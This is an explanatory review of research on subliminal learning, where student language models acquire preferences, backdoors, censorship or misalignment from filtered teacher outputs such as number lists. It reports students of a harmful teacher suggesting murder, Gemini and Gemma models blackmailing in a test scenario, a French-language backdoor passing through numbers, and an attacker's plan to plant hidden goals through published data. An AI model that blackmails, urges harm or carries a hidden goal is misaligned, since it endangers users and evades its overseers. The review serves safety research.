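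Opus 4.6 and other recent Claude models are a small exception. Roger's counting test showed no benefit in 2025, but Anthropic found that these models do somewhat better when they receive meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. The extra computation apparently has to run in parallel, so it can't support a long chain of dependent steps.

The system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no section on the paraphrase test. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used mathematics and physics questions with only a few known solution methods, and checked how often the model's reasoning showed one of them when its answer was correct. The model was about as open about its reasoning as other recent Claude models, but its reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret, with more jargon. This test can detect skipped steps, but it can't show whether the wording of the visible steps contains hidden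 information.

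## How does a student model acquire a trait from unrelated outputs?

Roger and Anthropic fine-tuned models on another model's reasoning to look for a hidden code. Fine-tuning on another model's outputs can also pass on that model's traits, even when the outputs contain no reasoning.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues released the first demonstration as a preprint in July 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to prefer owls, had it produce number sequences, filtered out anything that referred to the trait, and fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite animal did so 12% of the time. The difference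 of about 48 percentage points therefore came from the teacher's preference, not from training on numbers in general.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter, which mainly checks the format, discarded 23% to 38% of the number data.

A format filter would let through a number that stands for something, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives. When Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats and the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), they therefore also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag any sequence with a possible link to cats, including the character codes that spell the word. They then asked the student 50 questions about favourite animals. It answered "cat" 67.7% of the time on average over six runs, compared with 2.0% before training. The runs varied a lot, with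 a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 86%.

The change goes beyond a single word. Blank and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that loved haiku and from one that played a pirate. When asked to describe a garden, the first student wrote three short lines about blossoms and a breeze, and the second introduced itself as Captain Jack.

Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait. They took a teacher trained to give harmful responses, removed numbers with negative associations from its output, and trained a student on the rest. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the student replied that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the title of its article. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity. These answers were selected, so they show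 that such behaviour can pass through numbers but not how often it does.

Oskar Hollinsworth, an engineer at the research nonprofit FAR.AI who reviewed the study for Nature, compared the result to a course in underwater basket weaving. The professor talks only about baskets, yet some students pick up the professor's addictions to alcohol and gambling.

### Which traits pass

Cloud and colleagues found a strong and consistent effect in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through the company's service. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that service, so most later work uses open models, where the results are less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for bears, cats and penguins passed to the student, while preferences for bulls, dogs and lions did not. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts seven successes among the 18 animals in the original study. Nief and colleagues count only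 four, so the total evidently depends on how large a rise in preference counts as a success.

Some of the failures came from the training settings. When Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank, cat preferences transferred best at rank 8, the rank used in the original open-model experiments. Eagle, owl and wolf preferences transferred better at rank 64, and dolphin preferences didn't transfer at any rank. None of these preferences transferred when the researchers trained all of the model's weights, which is why they call the effect an artifact of LoRA.

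Lawrence Feng's *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (July 2026) reports subliminal learning at all ranks and with full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. More training can also help. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, a preference for peacocks appeared after ten passes through the data but not after two. A failure at one setting is therefore weak evidence that a trait can't pass at all. Still, the same researchers found that preferences for four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) didn't transfer at all, which they attribute to how the model represents each animal internally.

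The effect also depends on the model. It is weaker in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen. Nief and colleagues didn't find it in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues found it there for some animals.

A student can also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's. Students of a wolf-loving teacher often name the wolverine, and students of a dragonfly-loving teacher often like bees. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures this for many pairs of traits and finds that similar traits form clusters. A test that searches only for the word "wolf" will miss some of the transfer.

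The new preference may also depend on the prompt. Qwen normally runs with a short system prompt that gives its name and maker. A student that Nief and colleagues trained with that prompt chose the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without the prompt, the same student chose the wolf only 12.9% of the time. A developer who tested the model with a different system prompt could easily miss the change.

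### What can carry a trait

Numbers gave the strongest effect in the original study. An earlier Live Science report lists computer code and written-out reasoning as other carriers. Blank and colleagues confirmed the result for code after removing every sample that contained the word "cat" and having a language model look for subtler references. Researchers have since used a biased teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text as the carrier. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other work has transmitted abilities and backdoors (behaviours that appear only when a certain cue is present).

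A trait can survive several rounds of this training. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls and trained a fresh copy of the original model on its numbers. They then used each student as the next one's teacher, for ten generations. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation, then declined more slowly to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The researchers ran three such chains and had picked two of the starting teachers because most of their output passed the filter, so the trait might survive less well in a typical chain. In a fourth chain, the teacher mostly wrote text when asked for numbers, so the filter discarded nearly all its output and the trait died out.

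### The need for a shared base model

The effect is strongest by far when teacher and student start from the same base model, with identical weights before either acquires the trait. Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher with a preference for cats. The share of cat answers changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points, compared with a rise of 65.7 points when the student was also the 7-billion-parameter model. Exchanging numbers between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer, didn't transfer the preference in either direction.

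*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separates several things that "the same model" can mean. A model starts with random weights, its initialisation, and then learns from a large body of text in a certain order. The researchers used versions of Pythia-160M, a small model whose developers had trained it several times with different starting weights and data orders. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, and the median rise among those students only.

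| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than expected by chance. A student can therefore acquire the trait without sharing the teacher's base model, though in Pythia the effect was then small. The last column overstates the typical result because it leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls. The largest rises between different Pythia models tended to follow very long training, which made the students worse at ordinary language. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs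 was narrower in OLMo, with a median rise of 9.6 points for the former and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for the latter.

Tang and colleagues also found that a model that transmits traits well doesn't always acquire them well. A version of Pythia-160M saved partway through its original training passed a preference to later versions more effectively than it acquired one. A failed transfer between two models may therefore be weak evidence of how either would behave when paired with a different model.

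The same study covers a training method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, which makes a shared base model look much less important, but most of the signal was apparently about animals. The teacher's probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, including animal names. With only the teacher's most likely tokens and no animal names, transfer of a preference for bears fell sharply between copies of the same model and nearly vanished from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

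### Transfer through ordinary prose

Most claims of strong transfer between model families involve ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (November 2025) reports that students acquired positive sentiment toward Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan from normal-looking text written by a different model. The training sometimes produced the wrong preference, as when a student meant to favor Stalin favored Lenin instead.

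That miss is consistent with the main objection to these results, which is that prose can carry meaning related to the trait even after a filter has removed every explicit mention of it. A passage that never names Stalin may still express views that he and Lenin shared. Arthur Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* raises the same doubt about Phantom Transfer, a method of this kind published in 2026. Its filters may have left in details such as rainy weather or fish and chips, which any model associates with London. If so, the student learned from the content in the usual way, and transfer between model families is to be expected. Numbers are less able to carry such content, and transfer between families is weak or absent when the student trains on them.

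### Habits that pass from Gemini to its students

Google DeepMind researchers met a related problem when training Gemini. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Josh Engels and colleagues describe their June 2026 finding that deleting the fine-tuning examples that show a bad habit is surprisingly ineffective at removing that habit. Gemini first learns from a large body of text, then goes through supervised fine-tuning and finally reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that models that had completed only the first two stages behaved remarkably like the finished ones on most safety tests, which makes the fine-tuning data an obvious place to try to remove bad habits.

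Researchers studied three of Gemini's habits. It expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, sometimes doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising a document with that date, and resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. To find out where these habits come from, the researchers took the version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned and trained it several times on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's training data, changing only the source of the answers each time.

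The student doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. These habits largely disappeared when the answers came from OLMo's own training data or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The distress, however, depended little on the source of the answers and fell when the prompts changed.

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts alone was enough to produce the confusion about dates, and replacing only those answers with OLMo's removed it. But deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that led to role-play. After a deletion, the student has no examples of how to handle such requests and seems to infer this from the rest of Gemini's answers, whereas a replacement shows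 it another way to behave.

Google DeepMind counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Tang and colleagues reported four months later that some transfer is possible between such models, which weakens that argument a little. A better reason to distinguish the two effects is that the answers were ordinary prose on thousands of subjects, so they may have contained mild versions of the habits that the filters missed. Google DeepMind considers both this explanation and the possibility that the student infers a whole character from the answers and adopts the rest of that character's habits too, but hasn't settled which is right.

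Conmy repeated the work with open models from different developers. Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time in the test scenario. Training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on Gemma's answers raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting 844 prompts related to role-play from the training data left the rate at 26%, but having a model that seldom blackmails rewrite the answers to those prompts cut it to 8.7%. The behavior didn't transfer at all to a Qwen model.

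Political censorship also transferred. A Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state positions answered 20,000 prompts, and a classifier flagged only four of them as China-sensitive. After training on the rest, a small Llama model denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test on China-sensitive topics, up from about 1%. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* notes that answers about politics in general may be responsible, in which case the transfer would again depend on related content.

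### Random numbers without a teacher

In the opposite case, the data has no meaning and does not come from a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, took almost 20,000 prompts that ask a model to continue a list of numbers and filled in the replies with numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999. They then changed the stated favourite animal of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by choosing which of these numbers it learned from.

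First, they trained a student on all the numbers and used it to estimate how each one affects the answer "elephant". Training adjusts a model's weights step by step, and for each token the gradient $g_t$ gives the direction in which the error on that token grows fastest. A small training step moves the weights the opposite way. Let $q$ be the same kind of gradient for the answer "elephant", and $\bar{q}$ its average for 16 other animals. The influence of a number is then

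$$I_t = g_t \cdot (q - \bar{q})$$

Learning to predict that number raises the probability of "elephant" relative to the other animals if $I_t$ is positive and lowers it if $I_t$ is negative. Each effect is tiny, and in random data the effects roughly cancel out.

To remove the balance, Long and Paulo went back to the original model and trained it on the same lists, but not to predict the 27% of reply numbers with the most negative influence. The model still saw those numbers. After this training, it named the elephant in 80% of its answers, compared with 17% before. Excluding the numbers that favoured elephants instead reduced the rate to almost zero, while excluding numbers at random did not change it.

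The effect also appeared with other animals. The rate for cats rose from 2% to 54% and the rate for wolves from 4% to 45%, though the rate for polar bears barely changed. For elephants, ignoring half of the numbers worked best, raising the rate to 92%, but ignoring a tenth was enough to reach 50%. When the researchers sorted all the numbers by influence and ignored one tenth at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50%, which shows that the effect didn't come from just a few numbers.

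The numbers that work best differ between models, even between models trained the same way from different random starting points. This fits the finding that transmission usually requires a shared base model. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and aren't sure why it succeeds. They are partly unsure about the estimate itself, which worked much less well when they calculated it from the original model. Ignoring the numbers selected that way raised the elephant rate to only 25–28%.

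The experiment shows that a student can acquire a trait from data that no model with that trait wrote, because the information lies in which examples are selected. An earlier method similarly selects from existing text. It scores each example by how well it agrees with a teacher that has been told to hold a preference, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this method as an alternative to having the teacher write text.

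### How deliberate is the transfer?

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the trait and gave it to the teacher. The system prompt used by Blank and colleagues tells the teacher to imbue its answers with its love of cats, which could have led it to encode cats in the numbers. Results from fine-tuned teachers make that explanation less likely. One teacher that Blank and colleagues fine-tuned learned the preference from 400 questions and answers and had no such instruction when it generated its numbers. Its student still came to prefer cats, but more weakly, choosing them 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data.

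The student learns to continue lists of numbers by the same method that developers use for any other data, with no step designed to pass on the trait. Researchers do strengthen the effect by choosing a suitable rank, learning rate and system prompt, so a developer unaware of it might see a much weaker effect. The random-number experiment took the most deliberate work, because researchers had to calculate the influence of every number in advance.

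Gemini's doubts about the date and its blackmail behavior arose unintentionally in Google's ordinary training. A student model acquired them because another Gemini model had written its training examples. This is the clearest case of accidental transfer, although the mechanism may differ from the one in the owl experiment.

Hollinsworth told Live Science that an attacker might give a model a hidden goal, have it write useful training data and publish that data for others to download. Any model trained on the data from the same base could then acquire the goal. At the largest companies, Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse. Companies often train models on the outputs of their own earlier ones, and when both are fine-tuned from the same base model, they meet the main condition for transfer. A new generation trained from scratch does not meet that condition, so a trait would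 be more likely to pass through related content in the text than through unrelated data like the owl numbers.

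## What in the data carries the trait?

The numbers from a cat-loving teacher must differ from an ordinary teacher's, or the student would have nothing to learn the preference from. The difference has to survive a filter that removes anything related to cats, and it has to affect a copy of the teacher far more than it affects other models. The first explanation focused on individual numbers. Later explanations attribute the difference to a shift in the teacher's internal state that slightly changes which numbers it chooses.

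### Numbers that rise with "owl"

In 2025, Amir Zur and colleagues at Bau Lab proposed that models link certain numbers to certain animals by accident, which they call token entanglement. At its last step, a model turns a list of a few thousand internal values, $h$, into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. The score for token $i$ is essentially $l_i = u_i \cdot h$, where $u_i$ is a fixed vector belonging to that token. With more tokens than dimensions, these vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. If the model raises the score of "owl" by moving $h$ a small distance $\epsilon$ along $u_{\text{owl}}$, the score of "087" changes too:

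$$\Delta l_{087} = \epsilon \, (u_{087} \cdot u_{\text{owl}})$$

When the product is positive, the probabilities of the two tokens rise together. A teacher with a preference for owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" more often would also become more likely to write "owl".

The researchers tested the link without any fine-tuning. When they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal, "owl", which previously had a probability of 1%, became one of the five most likely answers. Telling it to love 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, including bears, cats and penguins, for which a teacher's preference also passes through its numbers. It didn't work for bulls, dogs and lions, for which the preference doesn't pass through the numbers. In the original training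 data, most animals' entangled numbers also appeared more often in lists from the teacher that preferred that animal than in other teachers' lists.

These tests show that numbers and animals are connected, but not that the connection lies in the output layer. The number is in the prompt and the animal comes later, so the model could connect them anywhere in between. Entanglement also accounts for only part of the transfer. When the researchers stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, which should remove most entangled numbers, the owl preference still passed about 28% of the time, down from 60%. Blank and colleagues argue that a simple link between two tokens should make the student say "cat" more often in general, yet their student never named the cat as its least favourite animal.

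### Positions where teachers disagree

Simon Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that preferences still pass to the student when it learns only from tokens that are not entangled with the animal. They traced the signal to a few positions in the text, which they call divergence tokens. Suppose a list so far reads "412, 533, 6". If a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would both write 5 next, the 5 doesn't help identify which of them produced the list. If one would write 7 and the other 2, that position is a divergence token. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappears when researchers mask these positions, so that the student sees the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The random-number experiment instead used masking to create a preference, by ignoring numbers that worked against it.

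Masking shows where the signal is, but not how differences in the teachers' digits lead to a preference for cats. Under any explanation, removing every visible difference between the teachers would remove the effect.

In some models, the order of the numbers matters less than how often each one appears. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in 10,000 completions from a biased teacher, then replaced each number in an unbiased model's completions with a random draw that followed those counts. The new numbers did not depend on the prompt or on earlier numbers, yet training on them still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia-160M, though only 5–36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. Similar earlier experiments had removed most of the effect in chat models, so frequencies alone are not a general explanation.

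Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, give a way to measure the signal in each example. For a prompt $p$ and a reply $r$, they calculate how much likelier the reply becomes when the model has the biased instruction:

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid \text{biased}, p) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral}, p)$$

Suppose the cat instruction raises the probability of a 7 from 0.25 to 0.30. Each 7 then adds 0.182 to the total, and each other digit subtracts 0.069. The cat-loving teacher writes a 7 three times in ten, so the average per digit is

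$$0.3 \times 0.182 - 0.7 \times 0.069 \approx 0.006$$

A single digit gives almost no evidence about the teacher, but the evidence from 100,000 digits adds up to about 600. The average is never negative because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the biased and neutral replies, which also measures the security of a steganographic scheme.

Liu and colleagues checked whether these gaps predict what the student learns. The gap for a single example correlated only weakly with the immediate change in the student, between 0.05 and 0.27. When they grouped examples by the size of the gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Some of this rise is expected because averages over groups are less noisy than single examples, but it also fits the idea that the trait builds up from many small effects. In another test, Qwen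 students acquired the owl preference far more strongly from the examples with the largest gaps, although in Llama only the top sixth of the data had a clear advantage.

### A direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues explain how those pushes add up to a particular trait. As a model processes text, it keeps a list of values, called activations, at each token position, and each layer adds to these values. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour towards a trait, such as talking like a pirate. Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector without the instruction.

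To test this, they measured two average differences. The first compares the original model's activations $h$ on number prompts $x$ with the cat instruction and with a neutral one:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{original}}(\text{cat}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

The second compares the fine-tuned student with the original model, using the neutral instruction for both:

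$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures their alignment. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos(v_{\text{teacher}}, v_{\text{student}}) = \frac{v_{\text{teacher}} \cdot v_{\text{student}}}{\|v_{\text{teacher}}\| \, \|v_{\text{student}}\|}$$

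In a hypothetical model with only two activations, the average is (1, 1) with the neutral instruction and (4, 5) with the cat instruction, so the teacher vector is (3, 4). After fine-tuning on the cat teacher's numbers, the student's average with the neutral instruction is (1.8, 1.6), so the student vector is (0.8, 0.6).

| | Average activations | Shift from (1, 1) | Cosine with the teacher vector |
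|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the cat instruction | (4, 5) | (3, 4) | 1 |
| Student of the cat teacher | (1.8, 1.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (2.4 + 2.4) / (5 × 1) = 0.96 |
| Student of an ordinary teacher | (1.8, 0.4) | (0.8, −0.6) | (2.4 − 2.4) / (5 × 1) = 0 |

Both students moved the same distance, but only the first moved towards the cat instruction. Its shift is a fifth as long as the teacher's and points in almost the same direction. In the real models, which have thousands of activations per position, this alignment rose steadily during training for students trained on a biased teacher's numbers and stayed at about 0.1 for the control students.

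Blank and colleagues also added and removed the vector to test whether it causes the preference, since alignment alone doesn't show this. When they removed the teacher vector from a teacher that still had the cat instruction, its numbers no longer passed on the preference. The numbers did pass it on when they replaced the instruction with the vector. Adding the student vector to the untrained model produced much of the preference with no fine-tuning. Removing the student's shift along that vector eliminated more than half of the trait. The tests gave similar results when the teacher wrote code or had learned its preference by fine-tuning.

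These results indicate that a single vector is the main cause, though not the only one. The researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each test, which gave them some freedom. In a more direct check, they measured how well the original model predicted the teacher's numbers. Adding the teacher vector at one position in the text closed 32% of the gap between predictions made with no instruction and those made with the cat instruction. That is a large share for one direction, but it leaves most of the instruction's effect on the numbers unexplained.

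The account also explains how digits can carry a trait that seems unrelated to them. Adding the cat vector makes a model talk about cats and also slightly changes which digits it tends to produce. The filter removes the text about cats but leaves the digits. Fine-tuning then adjusts the student to reproduce those digits. One way to do so is to shift its activations along the same vector, which also changes what it writes about animals.

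### Which traits pass, and to which models

If the student learns a vector, a trait should transfer only when that vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with preferences for 16 animals. They added each teacher's vector to the untrained model and, separately, fine-tuned a student on that teacher's numbers. The animals ranked similarly on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.752, where 1 would mean the same order. Four animals, including raccoons and frogs, had vectors that never made the model name them, and preferences for those animals didn't transfer either. The peacock vector worked well, but the preference for peacocks transferred only with longer training.

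A student can learn a vector even when no trait appears. Blank and colleagues added random vectors to a teacher, and its students learned shifts in those directions. The process is therefore more general than passing on preferences.

Tang and colleagues doubt that steerability itself determines which traits transfer. In Pythia-160M, steerability was also strongly correlated with transfer, but they could no longer detect the correlation after controlling for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Perhaps a strong preference produces both an effective vector and a clear signal in the numbers. The strength of the teacher's preference doesn't fully predict transfer either. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, teachers whose own training documents stated the preference at the start passed on much less of it than teachers whose documents stated it at the end, although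 both groups of teachers became about equally biased.

The vector account also explains why a different model hardly responds to the teacher's data. Two models may both have a direction for cats, but its side effects on digits need not be the same in both. Blank and colleagues checked this by adding each model's own vector to it and measuring how well the model then predicted a biased teacher's numbers. Qwen's vectors helped Qwen predict Qwen's numbers, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting them. When two OLMo models were built on the same base, each model's vectors helped it predict the other's numbers. Anthropic reports that preferences also passed between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

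### Why the optimiser matters

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. Suppose one weight has gradients of about 100 that keep changing sign, while another has a gradient that is always 1. SGD needs a small learning rate to keep the first weight stable, so the second barely moves. Adam makes their steps similar in size, and the second weight's small steps add up because they all go in the same direction.

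Blank and colleagues found that the gradients from a biased teacher's numbers had a small, consistent component along the teacher vector, which they believe carries the preference in subliminal learning. Under SGD, a few weights with very large gradients drowned this component out. The preference passed to the student with Adam but not with SGD, even when SGD fitted the numbers equally well. When the researchers froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and trained the rest at one uniform rate, the preference passed again.

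They concluded that language models need an adaptive optimiser such as Adam to acquire a trait this way, but two other groups found transfer with SGD. Nief and colleagues got similar transfer with SGD and Adam in the same Qwen model, though Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result. Tang and colleagues used SGD in Pythia, at a much higher learning rate. Adam evidently makes the effect easier to produce but is not essential.

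### Skills that a single vector doesn't reproduce

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on abilities that, unlike a preference for cats, are not easy to produce with an instruction or a steering vector. They created a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples until the teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to general requests, and the researchers removed any output containing a digit or a word used in the task's prompt.

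A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token in this material explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote explained none of the variation, although it did learn to answer with four whole numbers. Repeating the experiment with two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

The best steering vector found for the task explained 39% of the variation on ordinary test inputs, slightly more than the student did. On inputs unlike those in the teacher's training, it explained only 11%, while the student explained 29%. The result was similar for a second skill, counting letters, this time with a student that saw only the teacher's written answers. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best vector reached 48.8% and produced no correct answers when the count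 was outside the range used in training.

These students must have learned something that a single vector at one layer doesn't capture. This doesn't refute the explanation for animal preferences, since Blank and colleagues don't claim that a vector accounts for everything. But it makes steerability a risky test of whether a trait can be transmitted, because a skill that can't be steered with such a vector might still reach the student.

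Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a backdoor through numbers. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. The researchers also report success when the teacher's backdoor came from a steering vector, which suggests that a vector can carry even a conditional behaviour like this one.

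### A prompt that switches the trait on

The wolf preference largely disappeared when the system prompt changed, whereas a steering vector that acted all the time would change the student's answers under any prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with one of three system prompts (Qwen's default, one saying that the model was ChatGPT, or an empty one) and tested them with all three. The table gives the highest rate at which students named the wolf at any LoRA rank from 2 to 256. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

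| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

Each student named the wolf most often under the prompt it was trained with. Students trained with other prompts named it about 19% of the time when told that they were ChatGPT. That rate was similar whichever prompt they had trained with, so it may reflect the untrained model naming the wolf more often under the ChatGPT prompt rather than partial transfer of the trait.

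Using the same prompt in training and testing is not enough to transmit a trait. Students trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers named the cat at most 1.3% of the time when the prompt called them ChatGPT both times. Changing "Qwen" to "Claude" in the default prompt raised the highest rate of naming the wolf to 75.8% but nearly eliminated the cat preference. Nobody has explained why a particular name helps transmit a preference for one animal and not another.

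Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA changes on and off at individual tokens to find where the trait enters. Most of the effect remained when the changes were active only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and little remained when they were active everywhere except that word. With an empty prompt, the tokens marking the start and end of each message played the same role, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained and tested without those markers.

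This fits the steering account if LoRA supplies the vector only when the model reads something familiar from training. The vector itself can also work under a different prompt. When Nief and colleagues copied activations from a trained model with the Qwen prompt into an untrained one with the ChatGPT prompt, the preference appeared there too. They also found that, at ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in the learned weight change alone reproduced most of the effect.

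### Why it takes thousands of examples

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, asked whether a small data set lacks the necessary information or contains too much noise. They gave a teacher a known steering vector $\Delta_T$ and had it write numbers. They then froze the student's weights and trained only its vector $\Delta_S$. In one version, the student learned from the tokens the teacher sampled, and in the other, from the teacher's full probability distribution for each token.

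The student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists when it was trained on full probabilities, but it fell well short even after tens of thousands of lists when it was trained on written tokens. The small set therefore contained the information, but drawing one token at random at each position added noise that prevented the student from recovering the vector accurately.

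But averaging over many tokens should remove random noise, and at the start of training it nearly does. The first update pointed in almost the same direction in both versions. That direction was a poor match for the teacher's vector, because some parts of the vector affect the numbers much more than others. Chen and colleagues describe these effects with a matrix $F$, known as the Fisher information, and approximate the update from written tokens as

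$$F(\Delta_T - \Delta_S) - \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the average sampling noise. Its variance falls in proportion to the number of tokens, $N$.

Suppose the teacher's vector has two equal parts of size 1. The first affects the numbers strongly, with an $F$ value of 1, and the second only weakly, with a value of 0.01. The first update then sees the second part at a hundredth of its size. Further training gradually corrects the imbalance, in effect dividing each part by its $F$ value, but it divides the noise as well. With $N = 10{,}000$, the typical errors after full correction are

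$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N \times 1}} = 0.01 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{N \times 0.01}} = 0.1$$

Measuring the second part as precisely as the first would take a hundred times as many tokens.

Training on written tokens should therefore help at first, then do harm once it amplifies more noise than signal. With 500 lists, the student's vector was most accurate after 100 updates. By update 1,000, its error was more than twice that of a student that had learned nothing. The best stopping point came later with each doubling of the data, reaching update 880 with 8,000 lists. Writing new replies to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts, since both supply new random draws.

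Repeating old examples is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, kept the total at 60,000 training examples, including repeats, and found that traits passed more strongly when more of the examples were different. More data also made the trait more specific. With 1,000 examples, the students of a tiger-loving teacher might favour lions, and for only 2 of 16 target animals did preference for the target rise more than preference for every other animal on the list. With 40,000 examples, it did for 14. The share of unsafe answers from students of a malicious teacher rose from 10.7% with 10,000 examples to 33.7% with 40,000, against 2% in a control. A developer who tests only a small sample of the data could therefore miss a trait that the full set passes on.

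The noise explanation comes from a simplified case in which the student learns a single vector. Chen and colleagues have not tested whether it holds for LoRA or full fine-tuning, where the student can change in many more ways.

### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues call trait transmission an artifact of LoRA because it peaked at an intermediate rank and disappeared under full fine-tuning. They suggest that a student can match the teacher's digits either by learning the digit patterns directly or by acquiring the preference that produced them, and that training tends to produce the second solution only at some ranks. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of animal preferences under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

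However, Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank and 10,000 examples throughout. Low ranks need a higher learning rate under their settings, and tuning the rate for each rank restores the effect there. Much more varied data restores it at high ranks and under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia-160M after training all its weights. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, although LoRA can make it appear with much less data.

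The effect also exists outside language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network with the same starting weights was trained to copy only those three outputs and then recognised more than half of the digits correctly. The experiment did not use LoRA. When Blank and colleagues repeated it but let the second network change only the constants added at each layer, the closest equivalent to a steering vector, that network did no better than guessing. An ability can therefore pass between networks that share starting weights without a steering vector, which is a reason not to treat the vector account as complete.

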